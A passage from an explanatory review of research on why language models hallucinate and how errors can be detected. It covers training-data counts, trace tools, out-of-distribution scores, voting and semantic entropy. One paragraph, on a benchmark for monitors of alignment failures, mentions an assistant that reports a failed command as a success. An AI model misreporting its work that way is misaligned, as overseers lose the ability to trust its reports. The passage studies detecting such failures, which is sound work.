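Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples and δ is again a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, 2/E is 0.005. In the example above, N is 1,000 and the next term is about 2.4, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee any errors. With 100 million training examples and the same singleton rate, the term shrinks to 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. The same theorem shows that some calibrated learner would be wrong only about 20% of the time, so the bound is close to the best possible.

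The errors that the theorem predicts come from people who never appear in the text. The singletons, which are facts that appear once, only serve to estimate how often those people will come up, so the bound would hold even if a model memorised all 200 singletons. Under this theorem, the lone obituary is therefore no reason to expect a wrong answer about Orlik. The singleton rate also applies to a whole class of facts, so it can't rank one birthday claim above another.

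The bound does not apply to several kinds of claim. One is claims that follow from a rule, such as "572 < 120,523", which can be known to be true without having been seen before. Another is facts that appear repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala include references to books and articles in this second group, because even an uncited paper appears on its author's CV and in several indexes. They suggest limited capacity as one reason why models still invent references. The error rates that Zhong and colleagues found for obscure papers suggest that other causes of this kind matter a great deal.

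A model can also avoid the errors the theorem predicts by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never errs, but its δ is large as a result. Post-training can push a model in that direction, although they argue that test scoring rewards guessing. The theorem covers models that rely only on their training examples, so it doesn't apply when a search step supplies Orlik's obituary.

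### Changing the counts on purpose

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship by building training sets with different singleton rates. The first models were bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before. Each was trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%.

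The researchers then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and tried repeating some of them. In one run with Google's T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each, starting two-thirds of the way through training. False statements in the model's free writing fell by roughly 40%, and it remained about as accurate when asked directly for facts such as a birthday. They argue that repetition made the model more likely to produce facts it had learned with high confidence.

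The effect of repetition depended on its timing and on the model's design. Late repetition reduced false statements in the two T5 models but increased them in the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots. Early repetition reduced them by 8–10% in GPT-2. These models are small and old, but the experiment separates accuracy from evidence, which usually go together. Repeating biographies changed how often a model wrote something true without adding any evidence.

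Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identify a simple condition that makes error unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Since all the training data are true by assumption, a model with an innovation rate of zero makes no errors.

The converse nearly holds too. Suppose a million statements are absent from the training data and at most 1,000 of them are true. By assumption, any one that the model might produce is no more likely to be true than the others. Its chance of being true is then at most 1 in 1,000, so there is at least a 99.9% chance that the model can produce a falsehood. Another result in the paper implies that, with 95% probability, at least 98% of this model's output beyond its training data is false.

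The result covers only novel claims that nothing in the training text bears on, so it does not make every novel claim suspect. It assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out inference, such as working out Orlik's year from her age and date of birth. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework has no semantic notion of truth and treats a statement as a fact if the source could have produced it.

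They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and language models whether each new output could be a review, which doesn't test truth either. The share that failed closely followed the innovation rate. This shows that new strings from very simple models tend to be garbled, not that they tend to be false.

### Word counts as a detector

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of counting as a way to catch false answers. They used the RedPajama-INCITE models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose training text of 1.3 trillion tokens is public. They counted strings of tokens rather than pairs of entities, as Kandpal and colleagues had, so they did not need to know the correct answer.

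To search the text, they built a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows it. All the occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, as words with the same opening letters are in a dictionary. A program finds them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

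Zhang and colleagues cut each question into overlapping runs of one to five tokens (n-grams) and averaged how often these appear in the training text. For example, they looked up "for the Communist" and "21, 1848" from a question about who wrote the Communist Manifesto. They did the same for runs of one and two tokens in the model's answers. They also counted whole answers, as well as key phrases that GPT-4o had picked out of the questions. As an alternative to raw counts, they estimated from the counts alone how likely each token is given the few before it. For comparison, they recorded the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer.

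The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which require the model to answer from memory, and CoQA, which supplies a passage that contains the answer. In the main tests, an answer counted as false unless it exactly matched a reference answer.

On the two memory sets, the frequency of the question's wording predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.6 (chance is 0.5), but on CoQA it had no measurable relationship with correctness. The model's log-probability was a better predictor than the counts throughout. The frequency of the answer was harder to interpret. Very common answers were often wrong because they were stock phrases, but among less common answers, those with higher counts tended to be right more often. On CoQA, how often the whole answer appeared in the training text was strongly related to correctness, but less so under a looser marking rule. Part of that link may be because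 short, common phrases are easier to match exactly.

The researchers then trained classifiers to separate true answers from false ones, using equal numbers of each so that guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the standard deviation over five runs. The "trees" are decision trees, which classify each answer using at most three yes-or-no questions about the numbers.

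| Question set | Cutoff on log-probability | Tree with log-probability | Tree with raw counts added | Tree with n-gram scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2 ± 1.8 | 77.3 ± 2.6 | 78.1 ± 2.6 | 77.2 ± 2.5 |
| NQ-Open | 64.2 ± 12.6 | 58.8 ± 7.6 | 72.7 ± 5.7 | 55.2 ± 14.1 |
| CoQA | 69.7 ± 1.2 | 71.2 ± 1.2 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 0.8 |

Adding raw counts gained a point or two on TriviaQA and CoQA, about equal to the spread between runs. There are reasons to doubt the larger, 14-point gain on NQ-Open. The simple cutoff already beat the tree that used log-probability alone. Nearly all the averages for this set are multiples of 1/165, which suggests five runs on only 33 test questions each. A neural network given the same information improved only from 54.6% to 58.8%, with a spread of about 10 points.

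Some of the false answers that the counts helped identify were also trivial to detect. One branch of a tree isolated 57 false answers in NQ-Open, and in every example that Zhang and colleagues print from it, the model had answered only "Q:", which a one-line filter could catch. Asked when builders finished the Tower of London, for instance, it had started to write another question. The larger set of inputs also included the log-probability of the question, so we can't attribute all the gains to the counts. The tree's accuracy on NQ-Open still rose from 50.1% to 61.0% under the looser marking rule, so there is probably some signal, but not a strong one.

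Counts of zero were common. Of the five-token runs in the NQ-Open questions, 44% never appeared in the 1.3 trillion tokens, and neither did the plain phrase "asked king to send him". A sentence can therefore be new to the model without containing a new claim. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their counts ignore paraphrase and that larger models might behave differently.

### Finding the matching text

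A person could also read the matching documents instead of counting them. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that makes this possible for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For a typical answer, the tool searches the largest model's entire training text (3.2 billion documents, 4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds.

The tool first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text. It too uses a suffix array, looking up where the rest of the answer from each position would fall in the sorted list. One of the two entries next to that spot must share the longest opening with the rest of the answer, so a single lookup finds the longest match from that position.

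Most answers contain many such matches, so the tool keeps only those with the rarest tokens, about 23 matches for a 450-token answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, merges any that overlap and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. The tool highlights the matching words, and the user can open a document to read them in context. In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the user can open a web page containing those words.

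Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the retrieved documents as supporting evidence, or as the cause of what the model wrote. A page that reads "It is a myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" contains a word-for-word match for the myth. If a model wrote that Orlik "took up the chair of botany in 1927", the match might come from an obituary of another botanist. GPT-4o gave the top-ranked document an average relevance rating of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3, but it was rating relevance to the topic, not whether the document supported the claim. The tool is useful because it shows people the context, and often the original web address, so that they can judge them.

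Exact matching also misses documents that support a claim in different words. Tracing computer code has the same problem, because renaming a variable is enough to break a match. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, search by embedding first and then compare smaller fragments of the most similar results. This finds adapted copies, but they caution that a similar snippet does not prove that the model memorised it. For factual claims, looser matching would also bring back the risk of confusing "safe in pregnancy" with "unsafe in pregnancy", which are nearly the same string.

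### Repeated falsehoods and copied sources

A program that ignored pages debunking the Great Wall myth would still find many that assert it. Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce errors from their training text.

A high count in the training data can contribute to a wrong answer, even when the model has stored the right one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a different paper from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treats some errors as the result of competition between a common association and a rarer one that better fits the question. A model asked when Newton's successor became Lucasian Professor might answer 1669, the year Newton took the chair, because that year often appears with the chair. If the text linked the chair with Newton 900 times and with his successor 100 times, the wording of the question would have to favor the successor by more than nine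 to one to outweigh the difference. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) draws on this account to explain errors that occur even when the model has access to the right knowledge.

Models don't simply follow the majority, though. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines training sets in which each problem appears twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. Models trained on such contradictory data tend to prefer the correct answer, even though both answers are equally common. The paper also points out that this preference can be misread. If half the documents are right and the rest are split evenly among ten errors, each error appears in only 5% of all documents, so a model that merely copied the frequencies would seem to prefer the truth.

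The same arithmetic explains why agreement between sources is normally good evidence. People who make mistakes independently tend to make different ones, so when they agree they are probably right. Suppose each of three newspapers is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that both answers seem equally likely beforehand. If all three independently say yes, the chance that they are right is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 80%, and more copies would not raise it. Independent agreement is even stronger evidence when the answer is a year, because three independent writers would seldom arrive at the same wrong one.

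None of the counts in these studies separates independent reports from copies. Zhang and colleagues added up counts from sources including five yearly collections of web pages. The string "21, 1848" appears 4,200 times in those five collections, but a page that stayed online throughout could be counted five times. A second corpus is not independent evidence either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training corpora assembled by different groups and found that the document counts for TriviaQA questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

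Developers remove duplicate documents, but this wouldn't catch a rewritten press release or an encyclopedia entry based on the obituary. With one such entry, Orlik's year would appear twice and no longer be a singleton, although the obituary would still be the only evidence for it. A useful count would have to group documents by where each writer got the fact, which writers often don't say.

A model might in principle learn to give weak or derivative sources less weight, but evidence from a related task is somewhat discouraging. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models revise an answer when the prompt attributes a claim to a more or less reliable source. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at accounting for the source's reliability. The claims were in the prompt, not the training text, so the result is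 only weak evidence about what happens in pretraining.

### Closed training data

Most chatbot users couldn't run these searches, because the companies behind the leading models keep their training text private. Researchers who study those models have to rely on substitutes. For GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues took counts from a smaller public corpus and scaled them up to the size of OpenAI's corpus. Zhong and colleagues checked their citation counts against two public corpora and Google, and found that highly cited papers appear more often, on average, in all three.

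Averages like these can hide very large errors for a single item. In the same check, a search for "Is this tragic or comic" by H. White, a paper with no citations, returned 49.3 million results because the short title matched unrelated pages. Matching against the public corpora had the opposite problem and could miss a paper because of a change in capitalisation or punctuation. Citation counts are more stable, but they measure how well known a paper is, not whether the model names its authors correctly.

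Liu and colleagues say their tool would work for any model whose provider has the full training data. A company could therefore let users search for matching text without releasing the whole corpus, though users would still have to read the results.

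## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Counting requires access to the training text. Researchers who have only the model can still try to judge whether an input is unlike that text, using numbers the model computes while processing the input. They call such an input out-of-distribution, and they hope that flagging it will also catch invented answers. Most of the detectors come from image classification where, unlike with a chatbot, the training data are usually known and the possible answers are few.

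### From image classes to tokens

An image classifier assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of classes. The simplest score for detecting unfamiliar images is the largest of these probabilities, max_k p(y = k | x) for an image x and classes k, and a low value counts as a warning. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that this score tends to be lower both for images that a classifier gets wrong and for images from outside its training distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their score as a baseline that was still hard to beat.

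Suppose a classifier knows only cats and dogs. It might give "cat" a probability of 0.98 for a clear photograph of a cat and 0.55 for a blurred one, so the blurred cat triggers a low-confidence warning although it belongs to the training distribution. Given a photograph of an aeroplane, the classifier must still split the probability between "cat" and "dog", and it could give "dog" 0.95 without triggering the warning. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment will fix this, because doubt about which label to choose is different from doubt about whether the image came from the training distribution.

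A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary, and it classifies again at every position. Perplexity averages its uncertainty over a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a perplexity of 1.41. Three tokens at 0.1 have a perplexity of 10, as if the model had chosen evenly among 10 tokens each time. A program can compute perplexity for the prompt, before the model has written anything, or for the answer. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) lists several possible causes of high perplexity: bad grammar, content that doesn't fit its context, grammatical sentences with awkward meanings, and reasonable but rare content.

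### Mahalanobis distance

Another score uses the model's internal representation of the input, a list of numbers much like an embedding. A program collects these lists for a set of reference texts. It computes their average, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. For a new input with representation x, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

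D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose each representation has only two numbers, a and b. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so when one is high the other usually is too. The formula becomes (a² − 1.6ab + b²)/0.36. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the first scores 4.4 and the second scores 40. This is because the reference points form a long diagonal cloud, and (2, 2) lies along it while (2, −2) is far to one side. *ReMaD* (2026) describes this ability to follow stretched clusters as the measure's advantage over straight-line distance.

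Mahalanobis distance can only reflect differences that the representation preserves. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether the distance could pick out dogs. The AUROC for separating dogs from the three training classes was 0.537, barely above chance. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it represented them in much the same way.

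Unusual text can be hard to detect because a model produces one representation per token and many detectors average them. For example, token representations of 5 and −5 have the same average as two representations of 0. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that Mahalanobis distance can miss unusual texts for this reason.

### Telling BBC articles from the rest

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) applied Mahalanobis distance to summarisation and translation models. They fine-tuned a summariser on BBC news articles and tested which scores could detect CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit stories, and chat transcripts. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity of the summary did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.424, while Mahalanobis distance computed from the summary's representation reached 0.944.

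They improved on this by subtracting the text's distance to a background set, the web corpus C4. A text that is 40 from the BBC articles scores −5 and counts as BBC-like if it is 45 from general web text, but scores 25 and counts as unlike the BBC articles if it is 15 from web text. This relative distance reached 0.958 on CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.998 on Reddit. In the translation tests, however, no score got above 0.511 on legal documents. The model hadn't trained on that collection, but the documents shared more of their individual words with its training data than any other test set did.

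Ren and colleagues wanted to use the scores for selective generation, in which a system shows an output only when that output is likely to be good. They asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and measured the rank correlation between the ratings and the scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they pooled all the sources, the correlation was 0.385 for relative distance, 0.300 for perplexity, and 0.422 for a combination of scores, which was the highest. Among BBC articles alone, it was 0.053 for relative distance and 0.256 for perplexity. Relative distance could be used to identify kinds of article that the model summarised badly, but it was almost no help in finding the bad summaries of BBC articles.

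### Choosing a reference set

Ren and colleagues knew exactly which articles they had used for fine-tuning. But a general chatbot's training text includes court rulings, recipes, computer code and misspelled forum posts, and it is hard to think of an ordinary question that falls clearly outside it. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *At the Edge of Understanding* that truly out-of-distribution data is hard to define for such models. They began instead with a 25-million-parameter model that they had trained only on clean, simple stories, so any typing error was new to it.

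The leading models' training data is secret, so *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images, instead measures how much its test material overlaps with the training data of open models. Low overlap is some evidence that the material also overlaps little with closed models' training data, but a company may have trained on data that no open project used.

Most researchers use a substitute for the training text, and the choice changes what the score measures. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested distance scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. Distances based on a single representation of the whole sequence were usually no better than chance at picking out bad answers. The researchers got better results by measuring each token's distance from a reference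 set that contained only tokens from the model's own good answers. On two sets of questions, restricting the reference set improved performance by 0.2 to 0.3, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The distance then measures how much an answer differs from the model's earlier good answers, which is closer to a test of correctness than of familiarity.

Vazhentsev and colleagues then trained a regression on distances from many layers, together with the answer's probability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 0.353. When they trained it only on other kinds of task, so that TruthfulQA was unfamiliar to it, its score fell to 0.122, well below the 0.277 from using the answer's probability alone, which requires no training. Another way of combining the same information did better, at 0.283.

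*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no reference set. It uses the model's weights to calculate the point in representation space where the model would come closest to favoring all tokens equally, and substitutes that point for the average of the training data. One of the method's scores measures how far the current representation is from the boundary where a different token would become the most likely. With Llama 3.2 3B, this score ranked right and wrong answers to commonsense questions with an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.63 for perplexity. The method's scores reached about 0.78 on some mathematics problems with another model. The advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long, as they are for a question about Orlik's year. Although the method comes from out-of-distribution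 detection, it measures how narrowly one token outscored the others, and that margin can be small even on an ordinary question.

### Odd questions with good answers, and the reverse

Unusual wording makes models less accurate. Suresh and colleagues put typing errors into MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With errors in 5% of the words, GPT-4o mini's accuracy dropped from 82.1% to 74.9%, and that of the reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano dropped from 91.3% to 86.5%. With errors in 75% of the words, GPT-4o mini still got 68.8% right. A detector of unusual inputs would be correct to flag every question in that last test, but more than two-thirds of its warnings would be attached to correct answers.

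*Logical forms* gives an even clearer case, because its questions contain the evidence needed to answer them. One asks whether John is reading a book, given that either Jane is watching a show or John is reading, and that Jane isn't watching. The answer follows from the form of the argument, whatever the words mean. The paper also tried versions with made-up phrases such as "balaring a montery". Perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, but the right answers and the support for them stayed the same. Across ten open models, the correlation between a prompt's perplexity and performance on the valid arguments was only −0.09.

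A model's accuracy may depend more on how familiar the answer is than on how familiar the question is. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models, including versions of GPT-5.6, on Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit several clues. Both models and people did better when the answer was a common word or had a frequently visited encyclopedia page, while most other features of the puzzles had little to do with accuracy. A detector that uses only the prompt can't directly measure how familiar the answer is.

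A question can also resemble the training data even though the data doesn't contain its answer. "What did Isaac Newton eat on the day he became Lucasian Professor?" is a plainly worded question about a very famous man, and probably no document answers it. In the question about Orlik's chair, only the name is unusual. A detector might react to the name, but it would then also flag questions about the many well-documented people with rare names.

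Even if a model makes more errors on unusual questions, flagging those questions can be a poor way to detect errors. Suppose a model gets 40% of 100 unusual questions wrong and 10% of 900 other questions wrong. Its error rate is four times as high on the unusual questions, but flagging them all catches only 40 of the 130 errors, and 60 of the 100 flags are false alarms.

### Where the range of inputs is known

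These detectors are more useful when somebody has tested a model on one kind of input and wants to know when it receives another. Suppose a hospital uses a model only for questions about appointments and has found it 95% accurate on 2,000 past questions. If a patient asks about drug doses, the 95% no longer applies, and measuring how far the new question is from the past ones could alert the hospital. The past questions are the reference set, so it doesn't matter whether drug doses appeared in pretraining. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) likewise defines out-of-distribution as different from the inputs expected in deployment.

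Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained classifiers to spot unsafe conversations but left seven kinds of misconduct out of the training set. On those seven, adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity to a classifier raised the share it caught from 39% to 45%, a bigger gain than they got from a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. In one example, every software command in the training conversations had succeeded, so the classifier missed a conversation in which a command failed but the assistant reported success. An out-of-distribution detector flagged it because the error was unfamiliar. The benchmark also includes harmless conversations translated into Swahili, to measure how often a detector flags conversations that are unfamiliar but safe. Developers can check such cases and then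 add them to the training data.

Even with a known reference set, a score can rank inputs badly. Saghir adapted an existing score to detect spam and got an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when the spam and ordinary messages had similar lengths, so much of the apparent success had come from length. On hate speech, a distance score tended to place abusive messages closer to the reference set than ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.444, although a classifier trained on labeled examples reached 0.644 with the same measurements.

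This happens because a group's average squared distance from the reference point equals the squared distance of its center from that point plus the group's spread. If ordinary messages are centered on the reference point and have a spread of 9, their average is 9. If abusive messages have a squared center distance of 2 but a spread of only 4, their average is 6, so they look more normal than the ordinary ones. The same distance score still reached 0.742 on spam that Saghir had held back for testing, with lengths matched. Anyone who deploys a detector therefore has to test it on examples of what it is supposed to catch.

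### A model trained only on Classical Chinese

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, avoided the problem of an unknown training distribution by training a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on text they assembled themselves. The text was 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language Chinese authors used until the early twentieth century, with every English letter and Arabic numeral removed.

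Chen and colleagues measured the model's perplexity on 92 prompts about real events, 92 about invented events and 92 that added an invented detail to a real event. In one real prompt, the general Huo Qubing marches out from Longxi. In an invented one, Emperor Taizong orders a campaign against the Arab Empire. In a mixed one, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, which really happened, and presents the art of flight, which is invented. Average perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a real person's name creates an expectation that the invented detail breaks.

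The groups overlap a good deal. If the perplexities were normally distributed with the reported averages and spreads, the AUROC for real against invented events would be about 0.77. The score may also depend more on how common the phrases are than on whether the events happened. Hardly any of the full prompts about real events appear in the training text, but the phrase about Huo Qubing leaving Longxi appears 40 times and the one about attacking the Arabs never appears. A real event missing from the corpus might well have scored like an invented one, but the experiment included no such events.

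The choice of reference set also matters. General prompts in Classical Chinese, the in-distribution baseline, had an average perplexity of 229, and English text had 28,129. A cutoff between those two would flag the English text but miss nearly all the invented history.

Chen and colleagues also asked the model familiar and unfamiliar questions and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of" in its answers. They ran similar tests on GPT-2, a family of English models from 2019, and rinna, a Japanese family. The table shows the ratio of perplexity on invented events to perplexity on real ones, and how often answers contained an expression of doubt.

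| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, invented ÷ real | Doubt, familiar questions | Doubt, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.09 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.47 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110 million | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
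| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.78 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Invented history was significantly more surprising than real history for six of the eight models, and the ratio between the two rose with model size in both families. But none of the models expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions than about familiar ones. When asked for the population of Mars, GPT-2 XL gave 6.6 billion. The Classical Chinese model expressed more doubt about familiar questions, which Chen and colleagues trace to its training text, where officials open confident answers with the courtesy "this foolish minister does not know". The Japanese models were trained largely on Wikipedia, where hedging is rare, and they almost never hedged.

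The evidence on doubt is weaker than the evidence on perplexity. The Classical Chinese percentages are averages over seven stages of a single training run. These stages aren't independent, and Chen and colleagues call the difference between the percentages suggestive. The English test had only 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, and the Japanese test had 5 of each. GPT-2 XL, the largest model, hedged more on the unfamiliar questions, but not significantly more.

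All eight models are also tiny by current standards. The largest has about a thousandth as many parameters as the 1.6-trillion-parameter model in Li's study of obscure computer scientists. None had the post-training that teaches chatbots when to say "I don't know". Chen and colleagues conclude that models need explicit training of that kind before their words reflect their uncertainty. Their results are consistent with that, but they didn't test it by giving any of the models that training.

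## Agreement among repeated answers

Someone with no reference set and no access to the training text can still ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. A model that has stored the year Newton became Lucasian Professor should answer 1669 nearly every time, but if it has stored nothing about Orlik's appointment, the year it gives is likely to vary. Several methods therefore treat agreement as a sign that the model has stored the answer, although a model can also repeat a false answer.

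### Voting on the answer

Agreement can improve answers as well as test them. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each problem and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They called this majority vote self-consistency, a term that now also covers the agreement itself. Voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

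Voting relies on right solutions reaching the same answer by different routes while mistakes lead to different wrong answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can then work even if most solutions are wrong. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. Among 40 solutions, the right answer will get about 12 votes and each wrong one about 4. According to the guide, returns diminish after about 40 solutions.

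Voting can't produce an answer that the model never gives. UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, scored 0% at joining the last letters of four words, with or without voting.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions with higher length-adjusted probabilities. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same, at 74.1%, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. The vote count therefore contained information that the probability of a single solution did not.

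The winning answer's share of the vote can also serve as a confidence score. An answer with 36 of 40 votes is more likely to be correct than one with 9. But a program can only count votes if it can tell which answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters and much harder for sentences.

### Checking a sentence against other samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) extends the idea to longer passages by checking one sentence at a time. For each passage GPT-3 wrote, the researchers sampled 20 more on the same subject and measured how well these agreed with each sentence of the first. They tested the method on 1,908 sentences that people had labeled for accuracy. The method needs neither outside documents nor the model's probabilities, so it also works on chatbots that return only text.

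SelfCheckGPT tested five ways to measure agreement, using embedding similarity, generated quiz questions, word frequencies, an entailment model, and direct questions to a language model. The last worked best. For each sentence in the original answer, the language model is shown one sampled passage at a time and asked whether it supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and the sentence's score is the average over the samples. If 5 of 20 samples support "Orlik took up the chair in 1927", the score is 0.75. With 20 samples, checking a ten-sentence answer takes 200 calls to the model.

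Counting words takes far less computation. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval* counts how often each word of an answer appears in the samples and the answer combined, adding 1 to every count so that no word gets a probability of zero. Suppose the combined text has 200 words, 40 of them distinct. If "1927" appears five times, its estimated probability is (5 + 1)/(200 + 40), or 2.5%. If "1934" appears once, its estimated probability is 2/240, or about 0.8%, so it is more suspect.

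The module also pools the probabilities of words with very similar embeddings, so that a synonym counts as agreement. But words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so the module might also pool different dates, such as 1927 and 1934, and hide the disagreement it is meant to find.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in four steps:

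1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Sort the answers into groups by meaning. Compare each new answer with the first member of each existing group, and add it to the group if each of the two answers entails the other. If it fits no group, start a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
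4. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p.

One text entails another if the truth of the first would make the second true. "In October 1669" entails "in 1669", but not the other way round, so these answers go into separate groups. The comparison considers the question too, because "Paris" entails nothing by itself but is a complete answer to a question about the capital of France. The researchers tried judging entailment with general chatbots and with DeBERTa, a fairly small model trained for the task. They chose GPT-3.5 for most experiments because its judgments agreed well with people's.

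In the third step, Farquhar and colleagues average each answer's log-probabilities over its tokens so that long answers don't count for less. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36 before this adjustment and 0.71, the cube root, after it. Two such answers in a group would total 1.42, so the totals need rescaling. They concede that the adjustment has little theoretical justification, though it has worked in practice.

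When a company hides its model's probabilities, a discrete version of the method estimates them by counting samples, so a group with five of the ten answers gets a probability of 0.5. The researchers used it for GPT-4 and found that it performed about as well as the full version on models where they could compare the two.

Suppose ten answers about Orlik give 1927 five times, 1931 three times, and 1929 and 1934 once each. The discrete semantic entropy is

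−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.17

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The table compares this result with others, including three that involve grouping mistakes.

| Ten answers | Group sizes | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, all giving 1669, grouped together | 10 | 0 |
| Orlik, grouped correctly | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 1.17 |
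| Orlik, with 1927 and 1931 merged by mistake | 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
| Orlik, with one of the 1927 answers split off by mistake | 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1.42 |
| Newton, five giving "1669" and five "October 1669" | 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| Newton, ten wordings of 1669, each treated as different | ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

One wrong merger cuts Orlik's score almost in half, to below Newton's 0.69. For Newton, the model gave the right year ten times and only the level of detail varied. If a program ranked these two questions by entropy, the editor would check Newton's date first.

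The program made both kinds of mistake. When a model answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service with "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, the program treated the model as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the program grouped "brain" with "central nervous system" in answers about which organ encephalitis inflames. The two phrases are often close enough in meaning to group together, but the answer to this question depends on the difference between them.

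The score also depends on the sampling temperature, so a cutoff chosen at one temperature can't be used at another. For example, if the model's true probabilities for Orlik are the shares above, and each year is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 would cut the entropy from 1.17 to 0.48.

### The 2024 study

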